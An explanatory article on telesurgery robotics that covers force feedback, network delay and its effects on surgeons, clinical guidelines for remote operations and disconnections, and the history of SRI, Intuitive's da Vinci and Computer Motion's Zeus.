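Engineers express the goal of force feedback in terms of impedance, which is the force that something pushes back with divided by the speed at which it is moving. Honey has a higher impedance than water. The ideal is

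*transmitted impedance = environment impedance*

so that the operator feels exactly the resistance that the tip meets. Niemeyer and colleagues call a machine that achieves this transparent. With a stiff spring between the two ends, what the operator feels is closer to the environment's impedance plus that of the arms.

Inertia accounts for part of the excess. If the moving parts have an effective mass of half a kilogram, accelerating them at 1 metre per second squared takes half a newton, which the operator feels whether or not the instrument is touching anything. Friction hides small forces: if it takes half a newton to overcome the friction in the joints, the operator may not feel tissue pushing back with 0.2 newtons. Software can cancel some of the friction, but if it overestimates the friction, it pushes the arm without any input from the operator.

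Sensor noise limits how much software can do. If a joint with the 16,384-step sensor can turn through 300 degrees, each step is about 0.018 degrees. When the reading from a stationary joint flickers by one step between measurements a hundredth of a second apart, the computer calculates a speed of 1.8 degrees per second. The damping term multiplies that error, and the operator feels a buzz in the hand. A separate speed sensor, like the one on the reprocessing arm, helps. Smoothing the signal also helps, but it adds lag, which makes the machine less stable.

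Designers have to give up some fidelity to keep the machine from shaking. They also cannot know in advance what the arm will touch or how firmly the operator will hold the controls. A firm grip steadies the machine, but surgery mostly calls for a light touch, which Niemeyer and colleagues note is often one of the harder cases.

Scaling also affects force. Suppose a piece of tissue pushes back with half a newton for each millimetre of indentation. At 5 to 1, when the surgeon's hand moves 10 mm, the tip goes in 2 mm and the tissue resists with 1 newton. If the console returns that force unchanged, the surgeon feels 1 newton over 10 mm, and the tissue seems five times softer than it is. The console would have to return 5 newtons for the stiffness to feel right.

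Even perfect force feedback would reproduce only part of touch. Sheridan distinguished the overall force on the hand, which muscles and joints sense, from the pattern of pressure on the skin, which lets a fingertip find a small lump or an edge. Engineers could build sensors for such patterns, but nobody had reproduced them well on the operator's hand. Most success had come from showing the pattern on a screen.

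### Operating by sight

*Development of a Telepresence Surgery System* (Jensen, 1999) describes a prototype that returned forces to the surgeon's hands, but da Vinci surgeons mostly worked without force feedback until Intuitive launched the da Vinci 5 in 2024. They judged force by eye, from how far tissue stretched or dented, whether it turned pale under an instrument, and how taut a thread looked. Surgeons call this skill "visual haptics" and learn it through practice.

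Judging force by sight works well enough that surgeons have done a great many operations this way, but some materials give little visible warning. A thread about to break can look much like one that is merely tight. Pulling too hard can also tear tissue, and pulling too gently leaves a loose stitch.

Servais, Rashidi and colleagues (2024), in *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery*, tested how much difference force feedback makes to surgeons with little robotic experience. They randomly assigned 29 surgeons, who had each done fewer than 50 robot-assisted operations in the previous five years, to work with force feedback (15) or without it (14). Everyone used the da Vinci 5 with the same sensing instruments and a movement scale of 7 to 1. The only intended difference between the groups was whether the console passed the forces on to the surgeon's hands.

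Each surgeon did seven stitching exercises four times, on artificial models and on pig tissue. Force feedback was off for everyone in the first round, and the two groups started out about equal. In the remaining rounds, the group with force feedback used less force and made fewer errors.

| Exercise | Mean force in newtons (with / without feedback) | Mean errors (with / without) | Time in seconds (with / without) |
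|---|---|---|---|
| All seven together | 1.96 / 2.53 | 0.44 / 0.88 | No significant difference |
| Pig bladder | 1.71 / 2.40 | 0.59 / 1.76 | 659 / 781 |
| Pig aorta | 1.80 / 2.53 | 0.38 / 1.14 | 460 / 570 |

Servais and colleagues counted seven kinds of error, and only broken and frayed threads fell significantly across all exercises combined. These are the errors one would expect from pulling too hard, which makes the result more believable. Reviewers who scored the stitching on pig tissue also saw less tissue damage in the feedback group. The groups did not differ significantly in how demanding the surgeons found the work.

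This is good evidence that force feedback helps inexperienced surgeons stitch more gently in bench tests. It is weaker evidence about experienced surgeons, who have had years to learn to judge force by eye and may have less to gain. The groups' training also differed, since only the feedback group received instruction on the new instruments' force feedback. Some of the research team were Intuitive employees.

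Part of the reduction in force may also be mechanical, because a control that pushes back slows the hand even if the surgeon pays no attention to it. That would still be good for the tissue, but the lower forces would not prove that surgeons had a better sense of what they were touching.

The console lets the surgeon feel pushes and pulls at the instrument's tip, but not the force of its grip or any sensation on the skin, so a surgeon could still crush tissue between the jaws without feeling it. Servais and colleagues excluded forces below half a newton from their averages because users typically cannot detect them at the controls.

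### Force feedback in real operations

Evidence from patients has begun to appear because the da Vinci 5 records the forces at its instrument tips. *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* analysed 444 chest operations by 73 American surgeons between March 2024 and April 2025. The median force was 1.79 newtons with force feedback off, 1.67 on the low setting, 1.45 on medium and 1.32 on high. The share of time that surgeons spent above 6.5 newtons also fell with each higher setting.

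Force feedback, if it works, should produce a steady trend like this, and the 26% drop from "off" to "high" is close to the 23% in the bench experiment. But nobody assigned the settings at random. Surgeons who turn force feedback up may be gentler to begin with, or may do so for more delicate operations. Median force also varied by operation, from 1.42 newtons for removing a wedge of lung to 1.74 for surgery on the oesophagus, and instruments for holding tissue out of the way exerted more force than those for dissecting it. An uneven mix of operations and instruments could therefore account for some of the trend.

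*Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology*, a small study of rectal surgery, reported a much larger effect. The median peak force of an instrument that keeps tissue under tension fell from 36.19 newtons to 10.06 when surgeons used force feedback. However, only a few operations were done with force feedback off, so a single difficult patient could raise the peak for that group considerably. The paper cites tens of thousands of seconds of recordings as a solid basis for its findings, but all the recordings from one operation come from the same patient and surgeon.

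The same study compares force feedback to a "safety brake", which is a little misleading. Force feedback only makes the control harder to push, and a determined or distracted surgeon can push through the resistance, whereas a software limit can stop the instrument from going further.

Less force is not always better, since a surgeon has to pull hard enough to close a wound or hold tissue clear of the blade. Servais and colleagues note that surgeons still lack good evidence on how much force each task needs, and that future studies will have to establish whether patients benefit.

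## What delay and lost connections do

When the console and the patient are in the same room, the surgeon sees the instrument move almost as soon as she moves her hand. Over a network, the round-trip delay (the time from a movement until she sees or feels its result) can be long enough that she has to work differently. The connection can also fail.

### Where the time goes

Four things add to the delay:

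- **Robot:** The console reads the position of the hand, and the motors move the remote arm.
- **Network:** Commands travel out, and pictures and forces travel back.
- **Video:** A computer compresses each picture from the camera, and another computer decompresses it at the far end.
- **Display:** A screen that shows 60 pictures a second may hold a finished picture for up to 17 milliseconds (ms) before showing it.

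Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so 1,000 km of cable adds at least 10 ms there and back. Real networks take longer because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way takes time to process each message. In the randomised trial *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, the mean network delay was 20.1 ms over 1,000 km and 47.5 ms over 2,800 km.

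However, distance is often not the main cause of delay. *Telesurgery in prostate cancer* (Aksakal, Soputro and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese operation over a 52 km wireless link with an average network delay of 140 ms, about three times that of the 2,800 km route. Video can add even more delay. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* cites a test on surgical models 300 km away in which commands took 18 ms and the video took 350 ms, so a shorter cable would have made little difference.

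Hospitals usually check a link with "ping", a command that times a small message to the other site and back. *Telemedicine and 5G Technologies* calls this the gold standard for measuring delay in telesurgery. But ping measures only the network delay, so the surgeon's picture can be a third of a second old even when the ping is low.

To see what delay does to accuracy, suppose that the instrument's tip moves at a steady 20 mm a second towards a blood vessel. Before the surgeon can see the result of a command, the tip travels

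*distance = speed × round-trip delay*

An instrument moving at 20 mm per second travels about 1 mm in 48 ms and 7.6 mm in 378 ms. The shorter delay is close to the longest mean network delay in the randomised trial. The longer one is the longest total delay in a 2026 experiment led from Chicago. It includes the robot's own delay, so the two are not quite comparable.

The surgeon's reaction time adds a second error. If she takes 200 ms to react, the tip travels another 4 mm, as it would even without the delay. She can reduce both errors by slowing down. At 5 mm a second, the tip travels 1.9 mm during a delay of 378 ms.

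### Moving and then waiting

William Ferrell at MIT studied how people cope with longer delays in the 1960s, when engineers were thinking about controlling machines on the Moon from Earth. He found that operators stop trying to steer continuously. They make a small move, wait to see where the arm has ended up, and then make another. The time for a task is then roughly

*total time = undelayed time + number of corrective moves × (delay + reaction time)*

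A job might take 20 seconds without delay and need 10 corrective moves from an operator with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. If each move adds the delay plus the reaction time, the job takes about 26 seconds with a delay of 0.378 seconds and 52 seconds with a delay of 3 seconds. This approximation breaks down at very short delays. With no delay it would still add 2 seconds, even though operators who see the result at once don't stop between moves.

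Moving and then waiting for the picture to update takes longer but preserves accuracy, since each move starts from a current view. It works as long as nothing at the worksite changes during the wait, as with a valve in a reactor. A torn artery, however, keeps bleeding while the surgeon waits to see whether her clamp has closed.

### How late forces make an arm shake

An operator can wait for a delayed image, but delayed force feedback pushes on her hand even if she isn't ready, and it can add energy to the movement.

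Suppose the remote tip is touching bone. The console pushes back with 1 newton for each millimetre the hand moves past the point of contact, but the push arrives 50 ms late. The hand moves forward 3 mm at 30 mm a second, then returns at the same speed.

1. For the first 50 ms, the hand feels nothing and moves 1.5 mm.
2. Over the next 1.5 mm, the resistance rises to 1.5 newtons, when it should have risen to 3. The hand has put in about 1.1 millijoules of energy. Without the delay it would have put in 4.5.
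3. The hand turns back, but the force keeps rising to 3 newtons, because the console is still receiving the forces from the forward push.
4. On the way back, the force averages 2.25 newtons over 3 mm, so the control gives the hand about 6.8 millijoules.

Because of the delay, the hand gets back six times the energy it put in, when it would otherwise have got back the same amount. The motors supply the difference. The control is still pushing the hand backwards with a force of 1.5 newtons when the hand reaches its starting point. The tip comes off the bone, the force fades too late, and the operator's push carries the hand forward again into a harder collision.

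The swings grow if the delay adds energy faster than friction, damping and the operator's grip absorb it. A softer imaginary spring or more damping would help, though both usually reduce fidelity.

### Wave variables

Günter Niemeyer and Jean-Jacques Slotine, also at MIT, developed a more general remedy around 1990. The console and the remote arm no longer exchange speeds and forces directly. They exchange two mixtures of them, called wave variables:

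*u = (b × speed + force) / √(2b)*

*v = (b × speed − force) / √(2b)*

The console sends u to the remote arm, and the remote arm sends v back. The designer chooses b, which sets how much force corresponds to a given speed. Mechanical power is force times speed, and a little algebra gives

*force × speed = u²/2 − v²/2*

So u carries power outwards and v carries it back. A delay makes each wave arrive later but does not change its size. Any energy that comes out at one end must therefore have gone in at the other end earlier. The link can store energy for a while, as a spring does, but it cannot create any. In the bone example, the trouble arose because the hand's present speed combined with an old force to give power that nobody had put in.

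With wave variables, the link itself stays stable at any constant delay, but the delay distorts what the operator feels. If T is the one-way delay and b is the wave impedance, then for slow movements the link adds an apparent mass of b × T when the arm is moving freely. When the tip is against something rigid, the link feels like a spring of stiffness b / T.

If b is 20 newtons for each metre per second and the round-trip delay is 28 ms, T is 14 ms, the control feels 0.28 kg heavier and a rigid surface feels like a spring of 1.4 newtons per millimetre. At a round-trip delay of 378 ms, the control feels 3.8 kg heavier and the rigid surface feels like a spring of only 0.1 newtons per millimetre, much softer than many tissues. A smaller b makes the control feel lighter but the surface feel softer. The waves can also echo between the two ends, which the operator feels as a vibration, so designers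 usually add damping to absorb them.

The method keeps the arm from shaking, but at long delays it cannot tell the surgeon's hand whether she is touching bone or fat.

### Prediction and local control

When the picture is delayed, a computer can use the commands the operator has sent to calculate where the arm will be once they take effect, and draw an outline of the arm there on top of the picture. With this "predictive display", the operator can steer the outline continuously without stopping after every move.

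The forecast is good while the arm moves through empty space, because the arm's motion then depends almost entirely on the commands. It is much less reliable once the arm touches something. If a stitch slips or the tissue stretches more than the computer's model predicts, the outline shows a movement that has not happened, and the surgeon finds out only when the real picture arrives.

At long enough distances, prediction isn't enough either. A signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so the round-trip delay for an operator on Earth is at least 2.6 seconds. For Mars, it ranges from about 6 to 45 minutes. With a 20-minute round trip, an operator making 10 corrective moves would spend more than three hours waiting. If a bolt slips out of the gripper, only a computer on the spot can react in time. The operator therefore has to send goals and leave the movements to the remote computer,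 an arrangement called supervisory control.

This argument for computer control holds even if people are more skilful than computers. A person may know better how to grip the bolt but be too far away to do it. The argument also applies on a smaller scale in surgery. A force limit in the computer beside the patient can stop an instrument within milliseconds, whatever the state of the network, while a surgeon in another city would still be seeing a delayed image.

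### Surgeons under added delay

In the Chicago experiment, four surgeons operated on cadavers at a university hospital 1,096 km away (Merchant, Bianco and colleagues, *Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care*, *Annals of Surgery*). They did 12 gallbladder removals and 14 dissections of the right side of the colon. The robot caused 50 ms of delay and the network caused 28 ms. The team added up to 300 ms electronically to imitate a satellite link, for a total delay of 78 to 378 ms.

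Longer delays did not make the surgeons measurably worse. Their performance scores stayed between 4 and 5 out of 5, and neither the scores nor the workload they reported was related to delay. Gallbladder removals took no longer, and colon dissections got faster as the delay increased. Practice is a more likely explanation for the faster dissections than the delay itself, particularly if the surgeons faced the longer delays later. If so, practice could also have hidden some harm from the delay.

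With four surgeons and 26 operations, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care* (Bartlett, Bianco and colleagues, 2026), the abstract for the study's presentation to the American Surgical Association, also reports a bile duct injury, a serious complication of gallbladder surgery. The researchers attribute it to a poorly preserved cadaver rather than an error in dissection. One injury in 12 operations is too little evidence to show whether delay contributed.

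The larger problem is that cadavers don't bleed. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the time needed to control bleeding, the task for which moving and waiting should work worst. The study does show that experienced surgeons can adapt to a steady delay of a third of a second while dissecting tissue that keeps still. But it is weak evidence about operating on a wounded sailor, the patient the US Navy had in mind when it paid for the research. Several members of the team worked for Sovato Health, which supplied the connection, or Virtual Incision, which makes the robot.

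### The limits that surgeons quote

Stephen Bartlett, who led the research, told his university, the University of Illinois Chicago, that the usual 150 ms limit on delay was "just conjecture" and that nobody had done real experiments. Little evidence supports that limit, as he said, but other teams had done experiments. Mehran Anvari's group published measurements in 2005 of how delay affects surgical precision and the time to complete tasks. Aksakal and colleagues cite operations on pigs in which delays near 900 ms made the instruments lag noticeably.

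The 150 ms figure is close to the delays in the earliest remote operations. *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery* gives 155 ms for the transatlantic operation of 2001 and 135 to 140 ms for a Canadian service that followed. Surgeons could work with such delays, but these operations don't show that they would fail with longer ones.

Professional bodies have set their own limits on delay. The Japan Surgical Society's committee on remote surgery set its limits in *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (Mori, Hirano and colleagues, 2026). *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, July 2026) gives the limits recommended by a conference of the Clinical Robotic Surgery Association. The limits look inconsistent partly because they cover different parts of the delay.

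| Limit | What it covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | Round-trip network time plus signal processing added by telesurgery; excludes the delay the robot already had | Mori and colleagues |
| 150 ms | From the surgeon's hand movement to the robot's action | UIC, as a common belief that Bartlett disputes |
| 200 ms | From a console command to the instrument's response | Aksakal and colleagues |
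| 300 ms, ideally under 200 | Total delay of the remote operation | Fong and colleagues |

The Chicago robot itself adds 50 ms of delay, so with a similar robot the Japanese limit would allow a total of 150 ms. The longest delay in the Chicago experiment exceeded every limit in the table.

Confusing network delay with total delay can make an operation look safer than it was. Aksakal and colleagues define their 200 ms threshold as the delay from console to instrument, but the average delays they report for operations on patients, all below 200 ms, cover only the network. An operation between Shanghai and Kuwait averaged 181 ms, and a robot with a 50 ms delay would have brought the total to about 231 ms.

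The evidence fits a gradual decline in performance as delay increases better than a sharp limit. At 300 ms, a surgeon separating tissue layers can slow down and probably lose little, while one trying to clamp a spurting artery may struggle at much shorter delays. It makes more sense to set the limit for each operation by the most urgent thing the surgeon might have to do than to use a single number for all operations, although a single number is convenient for the people who buy network connections.

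### Uneven delay and missing pictures

Surgeons can adapt to a steady delay because they learn how far ahead of the picture to plan their movements. They cannot do this if the delay keeps changing. On the 52 km wireless link in China, the delay varied between 31 and 464 ms. An instrument tip moving at 20 mm a second would travel between 0.6 mm and 9.3 mm before the surgeon saw the result.

Aksakal and colleagues point out that delay peaks of 304 and 464 ms did not interrupt surgery in two patients, and suggest that the average delay may matter more than isolated peaks. That may be true of most peaks, since a peak does no harm while the surgeon is only looking. But two successful operations are little evidence that a peak would be harmless during a cut next to a major vessel.

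A buffer can even out a varying delay by holding early messages until the late ones arrive. The surgeon then works with a steady delay, but it is nearly as long as the worst one. If the buffer is too short, some messages still arrive too late to use. Varying delay also undermines the stability guarantee of wave variables, because a receiver that fills a gap by repeating the last wave adds energy that the other side never sent.

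Losing a single video frame usually matters little. At 60 frames a second, an instrument tip travelling at 20 mm a second moves a third of a millimetre between frames, so the surgeon is unlikely to notice the loss. If the video freezes for half a second, the tip can move 10 mm unseen. A frozen picture is also more dangerous than a black screen, because the surgeon may mistake it for a live view of an instrument at rest.

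If the console sends only changes in position, each lost command leaves the instrument permanently out of place. If it sends the full position each time, the next message corrects the error, but the arm has to make up the distance without jumping. Messages can also arrive in the wrong order, and a robot that acted on an old one would move backwards. Mori and colleagues require robots for telesurgery to cope with interruptions, delays, lost messages and messages out of order.

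Fong and colleagues call for a network that works 99.999% of the time. That allows an average of about a tenth of a second of failure in a three-hour operation, but it also permits a single five-minute outage each year, which could happen during surgery. Fong and colleagues therefore also want surgeons to check the state of the network before any high-risk step, such as cutting or repairing a major blood vessel.

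### Malicious interference

An attacker might read a patient's data, block the connection or alter the commands. Altered commands are potentially the worst, because the arm keeps moving and the surgeon may not realise at first that somebody else is influencing it. Blocking is probably easier, since slowing or stopping the traffic doesn't require breaking any encryption.

Both guidelines call for several layers of protection. Fong and colleagues recommend encrypting video, sound and control signals end to end, and checking the identity of every device, person and location for each operation. Mori and colleagues prefer a closed network separated from the internet and the hospital's patient records. They also cover less obvious routes into the system, including the manufacturer's maintenance connection, outdated network equipment and USB drives.

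Encryption keeps data secret and can expose tampering, but it cannot keep a blocked connection open. The patient's safety then depends on the same plan the hospital would use for an accidental disconnection.

### When the connection fails

*Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) describes five remote operations between two hospitals in São Paulo about 5 km apart. Near the end of the first, the removal of a cancerous prostate, a cable came loose at the patient's hospital and disconnected the console from the robot. A surgeon at the bedside took over and completed the last ten minutes or so of the operation without complications. The patient went home the next day.

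The network between the hospitals worked throughout, with a delay of about 12 ms, so a second long-distance line would not have helped. The failure was in a few metres of equipment that a network test can easily miss. In the fourth operation, the patient's hospital briefly lost power, and a backup supply kept the robot running.

A plan for disconnection has to specify who decides to stop, what the robot's arms do in the meantime, and who finishes the operation.

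Mori and colleagues make the local surgeon or local staff responsible for promptly deciding whether to suspend or end a remote operation that is no longer safe. This makes sense because they can see the patient, while the remote surgeon may have lost both the picture and the controls. Under the São Paulo protocol, the remote surgeon judged when to hand over, with no fixed limit on delay. That can work when the picture gets gradually worse, but after a complete disconnection someone at the bedside must be able to act without asking the remote surgeon.

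Fong and colleagues recommend that the two teams hold a briefing before the operation to agree on who will make the decisions in each type of emergency. The teams also need a way to talk when the robot's connection is down, so Mori and colleagues require a separate line for voice and video.

The guidelines differ on who is responsible for the result. Japan's hold the local surgeon and the head of the local hospital responsible in principle, unless the two sites agree in writing to share responsibility. Fong and colleagues recommend that the whole team share liability. In the expert panel, 76% voted for this recommendation, below the conference's 80% threshold, but a separate jury then approved it unanimously.

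Fong and colleagues do not prescribe what the arms should do when the connection is lost, and no response is safe in every case. If the arms go limp, they may drop an organ they were holding out of the way. If they withdraw automatically, they may tear whatever is in their jaws. Holding still is usually the least bad choice, but a rigid instrument can injure tissue that moves as the patient breathes. An instrument that cuts or seals with electricity should also switch off at once.

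When the connection returns, the remote surgeon should have to reconnect deliberately, as she does after clutching, and only once the bedside team agrees. Her hand will have moved in the meantime, so the arms should not resume following the console automatically. Mori and colleagues want hospitals to check beforehand that the robot behaves properly when a line fails, when it switches to a backup and when the original line comes back.

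If the connection is lost, somebody has to release the instruments, move the robot away from the patient (called undocking) and continue by other means. Fong and colleagues recommend that teams rehearse undocking, sudden bleeding and loss of communication before they start a remote surgery programme. They also recommend having a local surgeon who can do the whole operation or at least control bleeding. That surgeon should be in the room during the critical parts of high-risk operations, but need only be in the building for others.

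The panel classes an operation as high-risk if the chance of major bleeding requiring a transfusion is above 1.5%. Going by the transfusion rates it lists, removing a womb (2.1% to 4.1%) would probably qualify, and removing a prostate (1.3% at most) would not. The panel rated the evidence for its rule on local surgeons as low-quality but still made the recommendation strong. That seems reasonable, since nobody will run a trial in which half the patients have no surgeon nearby. Several panel members worked for companies that sell surgical robots or remote surgery services, so they had little commercial reason to ask for an extra surgeon.

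Japan goes further and does not permit telesurgery without a surgeon on site. Mori and colleagues allow a remote surgeon to operate only when the local team can finish the operation without help.

These rules limit what telesurgery can do for places without surgeons. According to UIC, about 60% of American counties outside metropolitan areas had no active general surgeon in 2019, and Bartlett hopes that remote operation will solve the shortage. Under either set of guidelines, a hospital in such a county would first have to find a surgeon who could at least stop the bleeding, so telesurgery can add a specialist but cannot yet safely replace the general surgeon on site.

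## How telepresence surgery developed

A group at SRI International, a Californian research institute once called the Stanford Research Institute, built the first working system for telepresence surgery. Philip Green, an SRI engineer who had worked on ultrasound, and Joseph Rosen, a trainee plastic surgeon, wanted to give surgeons more dexterity in microsurgery, such as rejoining cut nerves and small blood vessels. *Origins of Robotic Surgery* (George, Brand and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of what followed, based partly on interviews with the people involved. Two of its five authors, Richard Satava and Jacques Marescaux, played large parts in these events, so the account probably favors their projects.

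### From gloves to instrument handles

Green and Rosen's first concept, in 1986, used the virtual-reality equipment of the time. The surgeon would wear a headset with a three-dimensional picture and sound, and "DataGloves" with sensors that measured the position and bending of the hand. This was close to the sensor-lined jacket Minsky had described six years earlier, but it did not work well enough for surgery because the gloves could not track fine finger movements and the picture was too crude to operate by.

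Green's team replaced the gloves with handles from real surgical instruments and the headset with a stereoscopic monitor. A handle passes on only its position, its angle and how hard the surgeon squeezes, whereas a glove can in principle pass on everything the fingers do. But surgeons do most of their work through instruments anyway, so they lost little and already knew how to hold the controls.

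The machine consisted of a console and a remote unit. At the console, the surgeon wore polarised glasses and looked down into a mirror that reflected the monitor. The handles were under the mirror, where the tips of the instruments seemed to be, and a speaker beside them made the sounds of the operation come from the same spot. At the remote unit, a pair of cameras provided the surgeon's view, and mechanical arms held forceps, scalpels and needle holders that an assistant could change by twisting them.

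The illusion was so convincing that, in a study led by the vascular surgeon Jon Bowersox, almost every surgeon who used the system let go of a handle at some point and reached out to move tissue that was actually at the other unit. Jensen reprints the study in his final report to the US Army on the project.

The arms were less impressive than the picture. Early versions had four degrees of freedom. The tip could move in three directions, and the instrument could spin about its own length. Bowersox compared this to operating with a fused wrist. Keyhole surgeons would have been used to the restriction, since a straight keyhole instrument has the same four motions. But Green's team had designed the system for open surgery, where surgeons have full use of their hands.

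### Satava and keyhole surgery

Satava, a US Army surgeon, joined the project around the time Rosen left for another post in 1987. At a conference two years later, he watched a video of a French surgeon removing a gallbladder through small holes, and he urged SRI to adapt its system to this kind of operation. He argued that a computer between the handle and the instrument could correct the reversed movements of keyhole surgery, scale down the surgeon's movements, and reduce tremor.

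By his argument, a surgeon in the same room as the patient would benefit from the remote arm just as much as one in another city. For the next few years, however, most of the effort went into operating at a distance, because that was what the army wanted.

### A surgeon for the battlefield

Jensen's report gives the military reasoning. About 90% of deaths in war happen before the casualty reaches a surgeon. Rapid evacuation had saved more of the wounded who reached a field hospital, but it had done little for those who died before reaching one. Bowersox and his co-authors added that most soldiers who bleed to death do so within half an hour.

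Satava showed a video of the SRI system to senior army doctors, including the Surgeon General of the Army, Alcide LaNoue. In 1992 the army assigned him to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to develop the system for military use. There he helped run the programme that paid for much of SRI's later work.

The plan, called MEDFAST, was to put the remote arms in an armoured vehicle and drive it to the casualty. A surgeon at a mobile army hospital would operate over a microwave link while the vehicle carried the patient back. The surgeon would only try to control bleeding and limit contamination, leaving the full repair for later. The casualty would have been treated sooner, and the surgeon would have stayed away from the fighting. But a medic still had to ride in the vehicle to assist, and the remote arms would not have made the medic any safer.

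SRI first demonstrated the system in June 1993, during a field exercise at Fort Gordon in Georgia. Only one arm was ready, and a surgeon in a tent used it to work on pig intestines inside a mannequin 30 metres away. By October 1994 the system had a second arm, and SRI took it to the annual convention of the Association of the US Army, where 160 metres of cable connected the vehicle in the hotel car park to the console in the exhibition hall. Visitors could try it, and the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, put in a stitch and tied a knot although he had never operated on anyone. George and colleagues take this as a sign of how intuitive the controls were. It is reasonable evidence of that, but it shows very little about whether a surgeon could stop a serious haemorrhage through the machine.

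SRI had intended to compress the video for the radio link with standard computer equipment, but its tests showed a delay of about 200 ms, and the team wanted no more than 30 ms. The engineers switched to equipment that compressed the video very little, which reduced the delay but used far more radio capacity. In October 1996, surgeons in an SRI laboratory used the radio link to stitch with remotely controlled arms in a vehicle parked outside. SRI had also operated an older version of the system over 300 km of optical fibre that August, with the console in Livermore and the arms in Menlo Park.

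### Slower than bare hands

In April 1995, surgeons used the system on anaesthetised pigs. They succeeded in every procedure they attempted: removing gallbladders and kidneys, stitching damaged stomachs, intestines and bladders, and controlling bleeding from cut livers.

The operations were slow, however. Bowersox's team timed surgeons closing a cut in pieces of cow aorta. This took an average of 192 seconds by hand, over four attempts, and 483 seconds through the machine, over nine attempts, though the stitching was just as good. Repairing the thigh artery of a live pig by remote control took about 23 minutes. Bowersox attributed most of the extra time to the missing wrist motions and to instruments too big for fine work. Practice did not speed the surgeons up much, which fits that explanation.

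A wounded soldier might still have been better off with a slow surgeon than with none. Another comparison from the animal work was more useful for civilian hospitals. George and colleagues report that the machine was slower than open surgery but shortened microsurgery and keyhole operations, which are done with long, rigid instruments pushed through a hole in the skin.

The evidence on force feedback was mixed. Without force feedback and three-dimensional vision, Bowersox's surgeons took 16% to 20% longer, tired more quickly, and found small vessels almost impossible to stitch. His figures do not clearly separate the effect of touch from that of depth perception. But George and colleagues write that surgeons using SRI's force feedback kept breaking their sutures, and that after the feedback was switched off, a good picture made up for the missing touch.

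A group at MIT had similar trouble with another DARPA-funded manipulator, the Black Falcon. Its builders included Günter Niemeyer, who had helped develop wave variables. The machine could not convey the faint resistance of soft tissue, and when the team amplified the forces, the controls became tiring to move. The group also found that surgeons could see soft tissue give way before they could feel it. These results may help explain why surgeons worked for so long with robots that returned little or no sense of force. Intuitive later acquired rights to nearly all of the group's patents.

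### Why the army never used it

In July 1997, SRI delivered a complete system to the military's medical university in Bethesda, Maryland. Staff there used it for research and to teach medical students using pigs, but no one ever used it to treat a casualty.

George and colleagues blame unspecified "political considerations" for the failure to finish the vehicle. It was supposed to get a miniature CT scanner, patient monitors and a robotic nurse that would hand over instruments and supplies. SRI and a government laboratory had demonstrated the robotic nurse by 1999, but the project closed before anyone could install it. Contracts had also run late. SRI had designed an arm with seven degrees of freedom by 1995, but its most advanced working arm had only six when the project ended.

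Technical limits were probably an obstacle too, along with money and politics. The vehicle stood still in every test, although the plan was to operate while it was moving. The radio needed a clear line of sight, and SRI had specified a range of only 5 km. Jensen concluded that SRI had proved wireless trauma surgery technically feasible, but the tests support this only for pigs and parked vehicles. SRI never intended this prototype for use on people, so the army would have needed a more reliable machine before using one in war.

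### Lenny, Mona and da Vinci

While the military work continued, SRI looked for a company to commercialise the technology. Fred Moll, a doctor working for the medical device company Guidant, saw a market in keyhole surgery. John Freund, who had recently left another medical company, negotiated for SRI's patents, and he and Moll founded Intuitive Surgical in 1995 with the engineer Robert Younge. SRI's *Telerobotic surgery* dates the licence to 1995, while Jensen dates it to 1996.

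Intuitive kept SRI's arrangement of a console and a remote unit, and then fixed the weaknesses one at a time.

| Machine | Main changes | Remaining problems |
|---|---|---|
| Lenny, tested on animals in 1996 | Wristed instruments; three arms clamped to the operating table | Unreliable mechanics, poor picture, no way to change instruments |
| Mona, used on patients from 1997 | Instruments that staff could change while keeping them sterile | Instruments failed to engage about 20% of the time; no arm for the camera |
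| Da Vinci, used on patients from 1998 | Arms on a free-standing cart; a separate picture for each eye; a coupling that tolerated slight misalignment | Console connected to the arms only by a direct cable |

Jacques Himpens used Mona for its first operation on a patient on 3 March 1997 in Dendermonde, Belgium. He removed the gallbladder of a 72-year-old woman while a colleague, Guido Leman, stood beside her and held the camera throughout. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet* both declined to publish reports of the trials. George and colleagues attribute this to how unbelievable robotic surgery seemed at the time.

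Intuitive sold its first da Vinci to a heart hospital in Leipzig in late 1998. The US FDA had cleared the system in 1997, but only for viewing the inside of the body and holding tissue out of the way. In 2000, it cleared the full set of instruments for general surgery, including operations such as removing a gallbladder.

### The competition with Zeus

Intuitive's main rival, Computer Motion, started with a much simpler machine. Yulun Wang founded the company in 1990 to build an arm that would hold the camera in keyhole surgery and obey the surgeon's spoken commands. This arm, AESOP, became the first surgical robot the FDA cleared. Computer Motion used the 510(k) process, in which the FDA clears a device as equivalent to an existing one. That saved several years, and Intuitive later used the same process.

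Computer Motion then combined AESOP with arms that held surgical instruments to make Zeus, a complete system it introduced in 1996. Like the da Vinci, Zeus scaled the surgeon's movements and reduced tremor, and DARPA had supported the research behind both. But Computer Motion had kept remote surgery as one of its aims, and Zeus could work over a network, which the first da Vinci could not.

Both companies expected to sell mainly to heart surgeons, but their robotic arms had too little room to work in the chest during bypass operations, and cardiologists were getting good results by treating blocked arteries with catheters. The companies also fought over patents. Intuitive challenged Computer Motion's filings in May 1999, and a year later Computer Motion sued Intuitive for infringing nine patents. The dispute ended when the companies merged in 2003, and the merged company stopped making Zeus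 soon afterwards.

### Surgeon and patient in one room

The da Vinci found its market in urology. To remove a prostate, the surgeon must cut the urethra and then stitch it back to the bladder, deep in the pelvis. With ordinary keyhole instruments this was so hard to learn that many urologists preferred a large incision. The da Vinci's wristed instruments and corrected movements made the stitching much easier. Surgeons at the Vattikuti Institute in Detroit developed a standard method for robot-assisted prostate removal, and other hospitals took up the operation.

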